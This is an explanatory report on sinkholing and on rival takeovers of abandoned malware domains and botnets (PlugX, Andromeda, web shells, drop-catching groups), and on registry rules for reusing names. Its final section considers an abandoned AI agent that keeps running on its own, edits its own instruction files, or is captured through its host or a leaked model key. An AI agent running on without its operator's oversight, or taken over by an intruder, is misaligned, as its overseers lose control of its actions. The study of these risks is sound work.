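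The experiment also showed that counting IP addresses can greatly overstate the size of an infection. Torpig machines reported an identifier based on their hard disks, from which the team estimated that 182,800 machines were infected. In the same ten days, those machines used 1,247,642 IP addresses, nearly seven times as many. Internet providers often give customers new addresses, and one machine had 694. There were 13 addresses for each infected machine in Germany and about three in the US.

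Sekoia's 2.5 million addresses could therefore have come from far fewer infected computers. About 100,000 computers would produce that total in six months if one in seven changed its address each day. The daily figure is a better guide, though it leaves out computers that were off that day and counts several infected machines behind one office address as one.

Warning the owners of infected computers is harder than counting the infections, because a sinkhole records IP addresses but not names. Internet providers and network managers can often match an address to a customer. Senki's *PlugX Infections* describes how the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs sinkholes and shares the data they collect, worked with Sekoia to give network owners details of the infected computers on their networks.

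### Expired domains in hackers' back doors

Some hackers lose control of the systems they break into because they use other hackers' tools. After breaking into a web server, an intruder often leaves a web shell, a small program for controlling the server through a browser. Many intruders download ready-made shells, and some shell authors hid code in them that reports each new installation to the author's domain. If the author lets that domain expire, whoever registers it next receives the reports.

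watchTowr's *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, published in January 2025, describes how the company collected old web shells, extracted the domains they contacted and bought more than 40 that had expired. At about $20 each, they cost roughly $800. More than 4,000 compromised systems reported to them, including government systems in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria, one of them at Nigeria's Federal High Court. There were also universities in Thailand, China and South Korea.

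Many of the shells loaded an invisible image from the old domain. When a browser requests an image, it normally tells the server which site the image appears on, so these requests revealed the compromised sites. One type of shell also sent the password that the intruder had set to keep others out, which a hostile buyer of the domain could have used to log in.

One family of shells accounted for over 3,900 of the compromised sites. Because watchTowr counted domain names, the figure is not inflated as a count of IP addresses would be. It is less reliable as a count of hacked organisations, because one organisation may have several sites and some log entries came from hackers testing shells on their own machines.

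watchTowr only recorded the requests and replied that the page did not exist. It then gave the domains to Shadowserver, much as it had handed its buckets to Amazon. Criminals also look for infrastructure that other criminals have abandoned, and they have no reason to stop at logging.

### Removing PlugX from strangers' computers

Aimé and Meslay found that they could do more than watch PlugX. The worm already had a command to delete itself, and its other commands allowed a server to send and run a new program. They worked out two ways to remove it:

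| | Self-delete command | Cleaning program |
|---|---|---|
| Replies needed from the server | One, identical for every computer | Six |
| Infected computer | Cleaned | Cleaned |
| Infected USB drive | Stays infected | Cleaned if plugged in at the time |
| Effect on the drive's files | None | Moves the user's files back into view and deletes files the worm had collected |

Neither remedy reaches an infected drive that is not plugged in, and that drive can infect a clean computer later. Aimé and Meslay called the worm "nearly unstoppable" for this reason. They did not send either remedy on their own authority, and proposed that each country's police or computer emergency team decide whether to use one on its own networks.

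Sekoia built a website where officials could choose which networks to clean. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in removal and 10 went ahead, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor and the French gendarmerie. Those 10 mostly used the self-delete command. The campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 IP addresses, about 11 each. Some addresses probably had several infected computers behind them, and infected drives may have reinfected computers at others.

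The United States ran its part under court warrants, following a procedure described in the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, written by an FBI agent. When an infected computer contacted the sinkhole, the server requested its IP address. If the address was in the US, the server sent the self-delete command. The worm deleted its files and the settings that started it automatically, stopped running, and used a temporary script to remove what was left. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or send back their contents.

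A judge issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024, and eight more followed. In December the FBI reported that removals were continuing steadily and that many US computers still had the worm, but the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. On 14 January the Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

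At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the number cleaned. Much of the gap is probably due to the same inflation that Stone-Gross and colleagues measured, but the affidavit shows that some infected computers remained. Even if the US cleanup total does not overlap with the 5,539 addresses in the international count, the two add up to under 10,000, about a tenth of the addresses that contacted Sekoia each day in early 2024.

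### The dispute over removal commands

The US warrants relied on a rule that lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts. Investigators had used it twice in early 2021. In one case they sent a file to about 2,000 US computers infected with the Emotet malware, according to the Department of Justice (2021). In the other, the FBI asked to remove web shells from private companies' Microsoft Exchange email servers, according to another Department of Justice (2021) filing.

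The main argument for removal is that nobody else will do it. Most owners do not know their computers are infected, and a warning has to reach them through their internet provider and then persuade them to act. Sekoia told SecurityWeek that anyone who obtains the command address, or can intercept traffic to it, can use the infected computers. Deleting the worm would also end the need for a sinkhole, which blocks the worm's controllers only while a trustworthy party holds it.

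Opponents of removing the malware remotely object that the owners never agreed to let anyone run commands on their computers. In the comments on Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), one reader would have accepted it only in an emergency with no reasonable alternative, and pointed out that this malware had been active for years. Another argued against having providers cut off infected customers instead, because that would disconnect every device in the house and the computer would still be infected when it joined another network.

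Sending a command to infected computers could also damage them. Stone-Gross and colleagues could have sent Torpig an empty list of target banks, which might have stopped some of the theft, but they decided against it because they could not predict the effect on a critical machine, such as a hospital server. Tests reduce this risk but cannot cover every computer, and the person sending the command will not be there to repair a failure.

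The FBI's secrecy toward owners is harder to defend. The FBI asked to delay telling them until 11 January 2025, saying that publicity might lead the hackers to change the malware. But this variant contacted only one address, which the hackers no longer held, so they would have had trouble updating the copies already installed. Owners had reason to know sooner, both to check their USB drives and because PlugX can steal files, and removing it does not undo a theft.

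Using PlugX's self-delete command seems justified where a court has approved it and owners find out promptly. The command uses a function the worm already had, and without it the computers would remain open to the next holder of the address. The case for the cleaning program is much weaker, because it rearranges people's drives and deletes files. In either case, a company still lacks permission to send commands to computers in countries that have not agreed, so Sekoia left the decision to each government.

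Seizing a domain can also harm someone who has nothing to do with malware. *Sinkholed* describes how Susam lost a domain in 2019, without warning, in connection with action against the Avalanche botnet (a network of infected machines). He had used the domain for 12 years and took three days to notice the loss.

### Seizures that lapse

Sinkholes need maintenance, and their operators can forget to renew a domain. Alowaisheq and colleagues found that more than half of the domains seized over about six years were for sale again. These included 7,148 (14%) of the domains seized in the previous ten months, although infected machines often stay infected much longer than ten months. One domain that authorities took down in 2012 was under the attacker's control again in 2017.

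The Conficker Working Group made a more serious mistake. It had pointed about 212,000 of the worm's domains to three nameservers, whose own domains expired in February 2011. Other people registered those domains and gained control over where lookups for the worm's domains led. The day after the first purchase, 88,392 Conficker domains still depended on the nameservers, and 29,677 still did in July 2018. Alowaisheq and colleagues could not tell what the new holders did with most of the traffic. There were still machines to send it, since millions remained infected years after defenders had sinkholed the worm, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

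The FBI left a dangling record on a domain it had seized in 2012, which pointed to nameservers at Amazon even though the account there had closed. Alowaisheq and colleagues opened their own account and tried repeatedly until Amazon assigned them one of the same nameservers. They could then send the domain's visitors to their own server. The FBI did not answer their report, so they contacted the registry, which disabled the domain.

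Vu and colleagues studied a police campaign against DDoS-for-hire services, which sell attacks that flood a website or home connection with traffic. Police seized 49 domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023, and redirected visitors to a warning page. Twenty-five of the 48 services hit in December returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 hit in May returned. The new domains attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, so much of the old traffic did not follow the services. Even so, the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks.

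The researchers hosted the warning page and recorded its visitors until early August 2023, when the domain registrations lapsed. The visitors included one customer's program, which kept sending orders for three-hour attacks on a few targets months after police had shut the service down. Nobody seems to have noticed that the orders were failing. If, after the registration lapsed, a stranger had bought the domain the program used, they would presumably have received its orders, including the targets' addresses.

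## Criminals taking over other criminals' abandoned malware: Turla and the domain scavengers

Attackers, as well as defenders, register addresses that old malware still contacts. In January 2023 Mandiant reported that Turla, an espionage group that CISA attributes to Russia's FSB security service, had probably re-registered at least three expired domains that once controlled Andromeda. Criminals had spread this malware widely in the early 2010s, and Turla used the remaining infections to pick a target in Ukraine.

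Andromeda was an off-the-shelf product, according to Dark Reading's *Russia-Linked Turla APT Sneakily Co-Opts Ancient Andromeda USB Infections*, and it spreads by USB drive, as PlugX does. It has a list of domains to contact for instructions. By 2022 researchers had turned some of those domains into sinkholes, and others had expired. Turla needed only one that nobody had taken. Mandiant pieced together this sequence:

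1. In December 2021 someone at a Ukrainian organisation plugged in a USB drive that carried several old strains of malware, then double-clicked a link disguised as a folder. Andromeda installed itself and began asking for instructions.
2. On 19 January 2022 a buyer who used a privacy service registered one of the expired domains. Turla used it to collect details of infected machines.
3. On 12 August another old Andromeda domain got a new holder. Mandiant is confident that this was the same group, but never saw it use the domain.
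4. On 6 September Andromeda contacted a third address, a re-registered name at a service that hands out names under its own domain. From there it downloaded and ran Kopiluwak, a Turla tool that lists a machine's connections, shared folders and running programs.
5. On 8 September the group installed a second tool, Quietcanary, which let it control the machine. About 15 minutes later it began collecting documents changed since the start of 2021.

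The group held the first domain for more than seven months before sending any tools. Mandiant found several machines on which Andromeda was still requesting instructions, but saw Turla's tools on only one. There may have been more, because Mandiant sees only some networks. Mandiant's customers in many industries still have Andromeda infections, but none outside Ukraine received the tools. MITRE ATT&CK's *C0026* (2023) relies on Mandiant, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

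The group chose its target carefully but carried out the operation less well. It downloaded and ran Kopiluwak seven times in three days, although the tool collects the same kinds of information each time. It also mistyped a command and had to re-enter it, which suggests a person was entering commands by hand.

Researchers identified Turla by its use of Kopiluwak, a tool they already associated with the group, according to TechRadar's *Russia hacker group hijacks USB attacks by other criminals*. An intrusion with unfamiliar tools might have been mistaken for an ordinary Andromeda infection. Mandiant warns that busy defenders are more likely to overlook malware as old as Andromeda.

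### Turla's use of servers that were still active

Turla has also taken over command servers that another group was still using. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) and a companion report by Lumen Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of a US network operator, describe how Turla entered the servers of a Pakistan-based espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0156. Lumen counted 33 such servers over two years. Turla used them to install its own malware on computers that Storm-0156 had infected, including some at Afghanistan's foreign ministry and intelligence service.

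Anyone could register Andromeda's expired domains, so Turla did not have to break into anything, and no operator remained to object. Storm-0156, a Pakistani group, was still using its servers, so Turla had to get in secretly, by a method neither company has identified, and the group could have removed it at any time. The servers gave Turla more than the domains did, because an expired domain gives access only to the machines that still contact it, while a working server may also hold stolen files and passwords for the networks its operators have entered.

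Lumen believes, based on network traffic, that Turla moved from Storm-0156's servers into the operators' own computers in April 2023. For almost two hours on 4 May, for example, an IP address in Pakistan was both logged in to a Storm-0156 server and connected to a server Turla used to control its victims.

Lumen argues that hackers are badly placed to notice such an intruder. They tend to avoid security products, which can reveal their tools to the vendors. They also routinely delete the logs that might show a break-in, so even a server they use daily can be almost as unguarded as an abandoned one.

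Turla was selective here too. Three addresses in Afghan government networks contacted its servers for only a week, while three others contacted them for months and sent large amounts of data. In India, Turla mostly stayed on Storm-0156's servers, where it could reach data already stolen from military and defence institutions. Microsoft saw it install its own malware on only one Indian target's computer. Microsoft says this may reflect politics, the division of work within the FSB or a gap in what Microsoft could see.

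In March and April 2024, Turla reached computers linked to Ukraine's military through Amadey, malware that criminals often use to install cryptocurrency miners. Microsoft could not tell whether Turla had stolen this access or bought it, since Amadey's makers rent out the malware. Turla then surveyed the infected machines for ones of interest, such as those connected through Starlink, the satellite service that Ukrainian front-line units use.

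Microsoft counts at least six groups whose tools or servers Turla has used over seven years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists earlier cases involving an Iranian state group in 2017, and Andromeda and the Kazakhstan-based group Tomiris in 2022. Andromeda is the only one that Turla is known to have entered through expired domains, so Turla seems to look for other ways in besides abandoned infrastructure. It also still develops its own malware. *STOCKSTAY Another Day* (Jones, 2026) describes a tool that Turla has used since at least December 2022, including against Ukraine's government and military.

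### Old scripts on hacked websites

Other buyers of criminals' expired domains want web traffic they can sell. A hacker who breaks into a website often adds a line to its pages that makes each visitor's browser load a script from the hacker's domain. The script controls where the visitor goes next, for instance to a fake software update.

If the hacker lets the domain expire, the line that loads the script from it stays on the hacked site. Browsers still request the script, get no answer and usually show the rest of the page normally, so the site's owner has little reason to look for the line. Whoever registers the domain next can serve a different script, and browsers will run it.

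In August 2026 Infoblox described three groups that register abandoned malware domains, mostly by drop-catching. They appear to monitor hacked sites, as security companies do, and claim the domains when they expire. Together they hold thousands of domains that tens of thousands of hacked sites still use.

| Group | Domains identified | Where it sends visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Stuffy Squirrel, active since at least 2020 | Over 500 | Advertising networks, mostly for adult content |
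| Shady Squirrel, active since at least July 2023 | Over 700 | A gambling site, fake technical support, malware and advertising networks |
| Swiping Squirrel, active since at least 2022 | Over 3,000 | Mainly ZeroPark, a marketplace that resells visits to advertisers |

These three groups buy domains with bad histories, whereas Sable Squirrel, the group behind the football streams, bought domains with good ones. Stuffy Squirrel holds a domain that an earlier group had used in attacks on thousands of websites. In 2022 that domain was the second most blocked on the list kept by Sucuri, a website security company. A blocklist protects only people whose software uses it, so such a domain can still bring in many visitors.

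Stuffy Squirrel hides its script inside a copy of a legitimate drawing library. If a request matches the exact address that the original hacker left on a site, the server returns the library with 1,225 extra characters of code. Any other request gets the clean library, so a researcher who visits the domain directly finds nothing wrong. The script opens advertising windows only after a real click, which automatic scanners rarely make. It also notifies the group if its advertising server fails to respond within five seconds.

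Swiping Squirrel does not deliver malware itself, but it has little control over what visitors eventually see. When Infoblox followed one of its links, ZeroPark sold the click to another advertising company, which showed a fake "prove you are human" page of the kind that tricks visitors into running malware. Infoblox reported the activity to ZeroPark's owner, Team Internet.

### Several buyers on one page

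A hacked site often carries lines of code from several hackers, and different buyers may register the domains those lines load scripts from as each expires. Suppose a page has three old lines, each pointing to a domain now owned by a different Squirrel. A visitor's browser requests all three scripts, and each group's server determines whether to redirect the visitor. The group whose script redirects the browser first can sell the visit, and the other two can't.

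Someone who reaches the page from a search engine on a Windows computer might go to Shady Squirrel's fake technical support warning. Typing the site's address would not meet Shady Squirrel's conditions, so one of the others might receive the visitor instead. Because the same page can lead people to different places, the site's owner will find it hard to reproduce a complaint.

Infoblox has also repeatedly seen Shady Squirrel and Swiping Squirrel pick up domains from each other, so three or more controllers can use the same line on a forgotten page in turn. Only the site's owner can stop this permanently, by deleting the line and fixing the weakness that let the first hacker in.

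### Shady Squirrel and the return of SocGholish

In mid-June 2026 an international police and industry operation called Endgame disrupted SocGholish, a group that infects computers through fake software updates. The operation seized or cleaned more than 300 servers and 140 domains. On 27 June Shady Squirrel registered a domain that Infoblox thinks was meant for SocGholish.

Infoblox's researchers learned of the partnership by accident, while planning to record a call to the fake technical support line. On 10 July they followed a Google search result to a hacked site, expecting the support warning, and received a SocGholish update instead. Infoblox says the partnership gave SocGholish access to tens of thousands of hacked sites within about ten days of the police action. That figure is its potential reach, and the first confirmed delivery came almost two weeks later. If police seize a group's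 domains without cleaning the hacked sites, those sites can still serve the same group through somebody else's domain.

Shady Squirrel may do some hacking itself. In July 2026 Infoblox found the group's scripts, which used newly registered domains, added directly to the files of several websites. Either the group or its partners break into sites.

It also buys legitimate domains, such as a marketing service's content domain that it took over in February 2026 after years of inactivity. This works the same way as an old line of code left on a hacked site, but the media companies had presumably embedded the address on purpose. Staff looking for signs of a break-in might therefore overlook it as the address of a former supplier. The domain may also have been available for much of that time, and whichever buyer first noticed the requests to it could have had it.

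### Fights over botnets that still have controllers

When malware still has a controller, rivals sometimes delete it. Mirai, which infected hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers in 2016, searched each device for competing malware, shut it down and closed the remote login services that other intruders could use. In 2010 SpyEye, a kit for stealing bank logins, included an option to remove its competitor Zeus. Cryptocurrency-mining malware often shuts down other miners because they compete for the same processor.

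Criminals who get into a rival's control panel can take over its whole network at once, rather than winning one device at a time by deleting the rival's malware. In January 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 2 million devices, seemed to have gained such access to Badbox 2.0. Google had described Badbox 2.0 in a 2025 lawsuit as a network of more than ten million Android devices used for advertising fraud. Many were cheap TV boxes that came with the malware already installed.

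Kimwolf spread through residential proxy services, which route their customers' internet traffic through devices in other people's homes. Its operators tricked these services into passing commands to vulnerable devices on the same home network. Most of the affected services fixed the weakness after a warning, but the fix did not apply to Badbox 2.0, which does not sell proxy access. With access to Badbox 2.0's control panel, Kimwolf's operators could have loaded their own malware directly onto its TV boxes.

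The evidence is a screenshot from a former associate of Kimwolf's operators. It shows seven users of the Badbox 2.0 panel, one of whom the associate said was a Kimwolf operator. Krebs doubted the story at first, but found that two of the other accounts were linked to companies and web domains that an earlier investigation had connected to Badbox 2.0, so the panel was probably real. The screenshot does not prove that the operators loaded Kimwolf onto any of the devices, and the associate could not explain how they had got in.

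Badbox 2.0's controllers could still revoke the intruder's access. Krebs sent the screenshot to the email addresses shown in it and expected the intruder's account to disappear soon. A buyer of Andromeda's old domains faced no such risk, because the previous controllers had lost them. Kimwolf survived, and in February its operators were using an anonymity network to protect their control servers from takedown, according to Krebs on Security.

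### What the new controllers wanted

The new controllers mostly wanted access to machines or website visitors, and had little use for the original program. Turla used Andromeda to deliver its own tools. Stuffy Squirrel took over a domain from criminals who had stolen card details from online shops, and earned advertising money from the shops' visitors. These takeovers work as long as the old program keeps contacting the address and running what it receives.

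Turla's dealings with Storm-0156 are an exception. Lumen found that Turla took two kinds of malware from the Pakistani operators' computers and used one, CrimsonRAT, to collect data from machines Storm-0156 had already infected. Turla thus avoided the risk of installing something new. Using CrimsonRAT could also shift the blame, since investigators who found only that malware would suspect the Pakistani group.

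Using another group's access also has drawbacks. The first group chose the victims, so the victims' files may not interest the second. If the first group is careless, its malware may set off an alarm that exposes both. Microsoft expects the approach to work poorly against well-defended networks, where security staff would find and remove the first group's malware. Poorly maintained machines are therefore the most likely to be taken over by a second group.

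These cases include only takeovers that somebody detected. Infoblox believes that nobody had publicly described the three scavengers it reported, although one had been active for six years. Several of the Ukrainian computers that Turla reached through Amadey had Microsoft's security software switched off, so Microsoft saw Turla's malware there only weeks or months later. A buyer who only records what infected machines send, as watchTowr did with the expired web-shell domains it bought, would leave even less evidence.

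The known cases therefore understate how often criminals take over abandoned malware, and they over-represent groups whose tools researchers already recognise. They are also a poor guide to how likely any one network is to be taken over, because Infoblox counts the malicious domains that the three groups acquired but not the ones that expired and were never bought.

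## When a released name can be claimed again: the rules compared

Each organisation that issues names decides how soon someone else can claim a name its holder has given up. PyPI imposes no wait, many domains become available after about three months, and some names on GitHub and Amazon never become available to anyone else. The waits below are counted from expiry for .com, .uk and .eth names. For the rest, they are counted from cancellation or deletion, unless the row mentions a rename.

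| Name | Old holder can get it back | Wait before others can claim it | Who may claim it next | Retired for good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com domain | For up to 75 days | 35 to 80 days | Anyone | No |
| .uk domain | For 90 days | 95 days | Anyone | No |
| .nl domain | For 40 days | 40 days, plus a short random delay | Anyone | No |
| .de domain | For 30 days | 30 days | Anyone | No |
| .eth name (blockchain) | For 90 days | 90 days, then 21 days at a falling extra price | Anyone who pays | No |
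| US phone number | Depends on the carrier | 45 to 90 days for homes, 45 to 365 for businesses | Any new customer | No |
| S3 bucket, shared name | Only by claiming it like anyone else | Usually hours, sometimes two or three days | Any AWS customer | No |
| S3 bucket, account-scoped name | At any time | Permanent | Only the same account | In effect, yes |
| Azure storage name | For 14 days, if nobody has reused it | Several days | Any Azure customer | No |
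| GitHub account name, after a rename | Only by claiming it like anyone else | None | Anyone | Only in combination with a popular project's name |
| GitHub account name, after deletion | Not guaranteed | 90 days | Anyone | Only in combination with a popular project's name |
| PyPI package | Only by claiming it like anyone else | None | Anyone | Only if PyPI blocks it, for example after an attack |
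| npm package | Only by claiming it like anyone else | 24 hours | Anyone | No, but nobody can reuse its version numbers |
| Hugging Face author (2025) | Only by claiming it like anyone else | None | Anyone | No |

### From expiry to release

ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* sets three periods for .com: up to 45 days for the registrar to delete the name, 30 days of redemption for the old holder, and five more days in which nobody can recover it. Suppose a domain expires on 1 March 2026 and the registrar waits as long as it can:

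1. Around 1 February and 22 February, the registrar reminds the holder to renew.
2. On 1 March the registration expires. The registry then renews it automatically for a year and charges the registrar, which gets the money back if it deletes the name in time.
3. By 6 March the registrar sends a third reminder.
4. By 7 April at the latest, the registrar cuts off the website and email. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires an outage for at least the last eight days in which the holder can renew.
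5. On 15 April the registrar deletes the name and redemption begins.
6. On 15 May redemption ends.
7. On 20 May the registry releases the name, and drop-catchers compete for it.

A registrar may also delete the name as soon as it expires, which would bring the release forward to 5 April. In *WHOIS Lost in Translation*, Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2016) tracked 7.4 million domains and found that registrars' timing varied, although many researchers had assumed a fixed delay. About 20% of the expired .com names had a new holder within 300 days, which fits the 20–25% estimated from Infoblox's figures.

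Country registries make their own rules. Under the timetable on The UK Domain, a website about .uk names, the same holder could renew until 30 May, and the name would become available on 4 June. The registry, Nominet, publishes a daily list of the exact time each name will drop. Most respondents to Nominet's *2020 .UK Expiring Domains Consultation* (2024) wanted such a list, but several said it would not solve the real problem of specialist registrars taking the best names within a fraction of a second.

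The Dutch registry, SIDN, releases a .nl name after a random delay, so nobody can predict the exact moment. The German registry, DENIC, introduced a 30-day quarantine in December 2013 to protect holders from accidental deletion, according to its *New cooling off phase to prevent unintentional domain loss* (2013). Only the former holder can reclaim a .de name during this period. If they want to use a different provider, DENIC sends them the necessary code by registered mail (*Delete domain*), so that an impostor can't easily steal the name.

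### What a quarantine can fix

A quarantine mainly protects a holder who released the name by mistake. The outage during the quarantine can also prompt other people to update their references, but only if they run into it and understand it.

SIDN has tried to make the quarantine more useful by warning former holders. During the 40 days, its system counts DNS lookups for the cancelled domain's mail records, which show that someone is still trying to send email there. In *Data breach prevention for all 6.2 million .nl domain names*, Wullink, Müller and colleagues describe two pilots in 2021 in which the system checked 25,631 cancelled names and sent alerts about 1,408. It rated 209 as high risk. Former holders reinstated only five of the 1,408, or 0.4%, compared with 0.2% of all .nl names in quarantine at the time.

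The team says that five names are too few to show whether the warnings worked. Some former holders may have dealt with the mail another way, such as by telling their contacts. Still, about one in twenty cancelled names received enough mail lookups to trigger a warning, and nearly all of those names continued towards release.

Ethereum Name Service names, such as gold.eth, stand in for the long addresses of cryptocurrency wallets. After a name expires, the old holder has 90 days to renew it, and it keeps working during that time. Anyone can then buy the name, but must pay an extra charge that starts at $100 million and falls to zero over 21 days. The charge roughly halves each day, so it is still about $98,000 after ten days. It is meant to give the name to the buyer who values it most instead of the one with the fastest software.

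Muzammil, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Panning for gold.eth*, found 241,283 expired names that had passed to new holders. Buyers paid the extra charge for 16,092 of them, and another 20,014 changed hands on the day the charge reached zero, so buyers were still racing for many names after the price had fallen. An expired name keeps directing payments to the old wallet until a new holder changes it, and none of the popular wallet apps the team tested warned the sender. The team identified 2,633 payments, averaging about $4,700, that people had probably meant for the previous holder. The 90 days did not help those senders, because payments kept working as usual until a new holder redirected them.

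### Yahoo's recycled mailboxes

In June 2013 Yahoo announced that it would give new users account names that nobody had used for at least a year, including some with mailboxes. Before reassigning a name, it would reject incoming mail for 30 days so senders would learn that the mailbox had closed. It would also unsubscribe the address from newsletters.

Rejecting mail for 30 days worked best for senders who wrote often and processed the rejections. A weekly newsletter would have had about four messages rejected, but a company that wrote once a year had about a one in twelve chance of writing during that period. A website that sends password resets only on request might not have written for years. By September, some new holders were telling reporters they were receiving the previous holder's personal mail, including messages that could have let them into that person's other accounts.

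Yahoo and Facebook engineers proposed a remedy that works whatever the length of the waiting period. RFC 7293 (2014), a proposed internet standard by Mills and Kucherawy, lets a sender include in a message the date when it confirmed the recipient's address. Suppose a shop confirmed a customer's address on 3 May 2012, and Yahoo gave the address to someone else on 20 August 2013. If the shop sends a password reset in 2014, it adds a header called Require-Recipient-Valid-Since, containing the address and the 2012 date. Yahoo checks that date against its own records, sees that the address has a new owner since then, and rejects the message.

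The US reassigned numbers database compares dates in the same way for phone numbers, but the caller has to query it separately. With the mail header, the provider checks each message as it arrives. The sender has to record when it last confirmed the address, and the provider has to support the check. A mail server that does not recognise the header will normally deliver the message anyway. The header also cannot help much when a whole domain has expired, because the new holder runs the mail server.

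### Names that nobody can reuse

A provider can avoid the problem by never reissuing a name, as Google does with Gmail addresses. GitHub does this only for popular projects. Besides applying the limit of 100 clones in a week, GitHub retires a project's old address after a rename if its automation service used the project more than 100 times in a week or if the project is in its marketplace of automation tools, according to its *Username reference*. It also retires the old names of public container images (ready-to-run software packages) once they pass 5,000 downloads.

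GitHub lets anyone claim a renamed account's old name immediately, while its *Personal account reference* lists a 90-day wait for a deleted account's name. Renaming is more dangerous because deleting an account breaks its links immediately and renaming it doesn't.

After the maker of a popular programming tool deleted his GitHub account in 2018, a post on the programming blog Donat Studios argued that GitHub should retire every deleted account's names or give each repository a permanent link. The writer called GitHub's popularity rule "a decent half step". He came to think that reuse of the full path (the account name plus the project name) mattered more than reuse of the account name. A permanent link would solve this because it would identify one particular repository, and would fail if that repository disappeared, even if someone else had claimed the name.

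### Bucket names tied to an account

The account-scoped bucket names that Amazon introduced in March 2026 come close to this idea. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* gives the format as a name the customer chooses, followed by the 12-digit account number, the region and the letters "an". For example, "mybucket" in Amazon's Virginia region would become mybucket-123456789012-us-east-1-an. S3 rejects other accounts' attempts to create a bucket with that ending, even after the original bucket has been deleted.

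Amazon uses an account number that the customer doesn't choose in the address, whereas GitHub and Hugging Face use a reusable account name. As long as Amazon never reissues account numbers, the number will protect the address from takeover even after the account is closed. It does not protect against someone who gets into the account, for example with a leaked key.

The new account-scoped names are optional, and customers still get a name from the shared pool by default, but an administrator can require everyone in an organisation to use the new names for new buckets. The short delay before a deleted name returns to the shared pool is a side effect of S3's size, not a quarantine. AWS's *A conflicting conditional operation is currently in progress against this resource* explains that a deletion can take 48 to 72 hours to reach all of Amazon's regions, though customers can often reuse the name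 within a few hours.

The new format doesn't help with references to old buckets. According to AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*, customers can't rename an existing bucket, so they have to create a new one, copy the data and update every program that used the old address. AWS suggests that customers who then want to delete the old bucket wait until requests stop and then another 14 days, but it calls keeping the bucket indefinitely, even empty, the safest approach. Keeping it is better because a program that runs once a year, or someone following an old installation guide months later, could still use the old address after 14 days without requests.

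### The cost of holding names back

Phone numbers are scarce, which limits how long they can be held before reassignment. Besides its 45-day minimum, the FCC sets a maximum of 90 days for numbers that belonged to households and 365 for those that belonged to businesses. With 35 million disconnections a year, a nine-year quarantine would keep about 315 million numbers idle, equal to more than a third of the numbers in use. Domains are not scarce, so a permanent ban on re-registration would mostly cost registries some fees and stop honest buyers from reusing a good name.

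The risk of squatting is a better argument for allowing reuse. If deletion retired every name, someone could register thousands of attractive package names and delete them, and nobody else could use them. GitHub's popularity rule avoids this, but it misses projects that become popular later. Amazon's account-scoped names avoid it too, since every customer can have a "mybucket". But rules against squatting can also affect careful owners. GitHub forbids people from holding account names inactively for future use, and may remove or rename such accounts. Read strictly, the rule covers a developer who registers their own old name and leaves the account empty to protect their users.

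People also need to be able to delete things, such as code they no longer want to publish. A registry can allow this without freeing the name. PyPI already blocks names such as ctx after an attack, and it could also block any deleted name that had real users. That rule would have stopped the hijack of pingdomv3. An author who changed their mind could ask for the name back.

Domain holders usually have to keep paying to stop others from claiming their names. SIDN's *Cancelling your domain name* advises people never to just cancel a name, because traffic may continue for years. The 107 lapsed Belgian public-service domains cost their buyer €8 each. If renewals cost the same, keeping them all would have cost the former holders only about €860 a year. But the payments have no end date, and a company that has closed cannot keep making them. In an insolvency, a registrar can cancel a .nl name if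 the receiver, who winds up the company's affairs, doesn't ask in time to keep it.

SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable* recommends that holders who decide to give up a name first check whether it still receives traffic, remove its email addresses from online accounts and tell anyone who might still use it. This is good advice for a company that is rebranding, but it doesn't help with names that expire because nobody remembers them.

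### Waiting periods and the age of old references

Apart from those for business phone numbers, the longest fixed waits in the table last about three months, but the live references in the cases lasted much longer. Copies of Houseparty were still checking for updates three years after the network closed. Nearly 30,000 Conficker domains still depended on the lost nameservers after seven years, and Turla found machines infected with Andromeda about a decade after criminals had spread it. Requests for the Emscripten installer were still arriving more than nine years after the documentation dropped the link, roughly forty times the 80 days a .com name usually takes to come free.

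Doubling or tripling a quarantine would therefore do little to protect forgotten machines, though it would help a small firm whose only administrator was ill. A quarantine that outlasted most live references would retire the name almost permanently.

A registry could instead extend the wait for names that still receive traffic. SIDN already counts mail lookups for cancelled names, and GitHub already uses clone counts to decide which addresses to retire, so neither would need a new kind of measurement. The threshold would be difficult to set, because in a simple count automated scanning could pass for real use. Scanning was almost the only traffic to most of the domains that So and colleagues registered. Anyone could also keep a name out of circulation by sending it fake requests. Requiring requests from many separate networks over several months would make both problems less likely, but it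 would still miss a laptop that checks for updates once a year.

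## Whether an abandoned AI agent runs on alone or is captured

An AI agent depends on many of the resources in the earlier cases at once, and after its operator vanishes they fail or change hands at different times. One example is OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose old names strangers seized in January 2026. It keeps its instructions, personality, memory and notes about its owner in plain text files, all of which it can edit, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe in *Agents of Chaos*. Every 30 minutes, by default, the program prompts the agent's language model to go through a checklist. If nothing needs doing, the owner sees no message.

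That half-hourly check could keep an agent running after its operator has left. It makes about 17,500 model requests a year, which somebody has to pay for unless the model runs on the agent's own machine. But Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely set themselves tasks, even when an owner told them to act independently, and usually waited for detailed instructions from a person. An abandoned agent of this kind would spend most of its time going through an old list.

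| Part of the agent | When the operator vanishes | Who could take it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host machine | A rented server runs until a payment fails, and a home computer until someone switches it off | An intruder, through an open control panel or an unrepaired flaw | Within hours, if it is open to the internet |
| Model access | A paid key works until the money runs out or someone cancels it; a model on the agent's own machine keeps working | Anyone who finds the key | Minutes after a leak |
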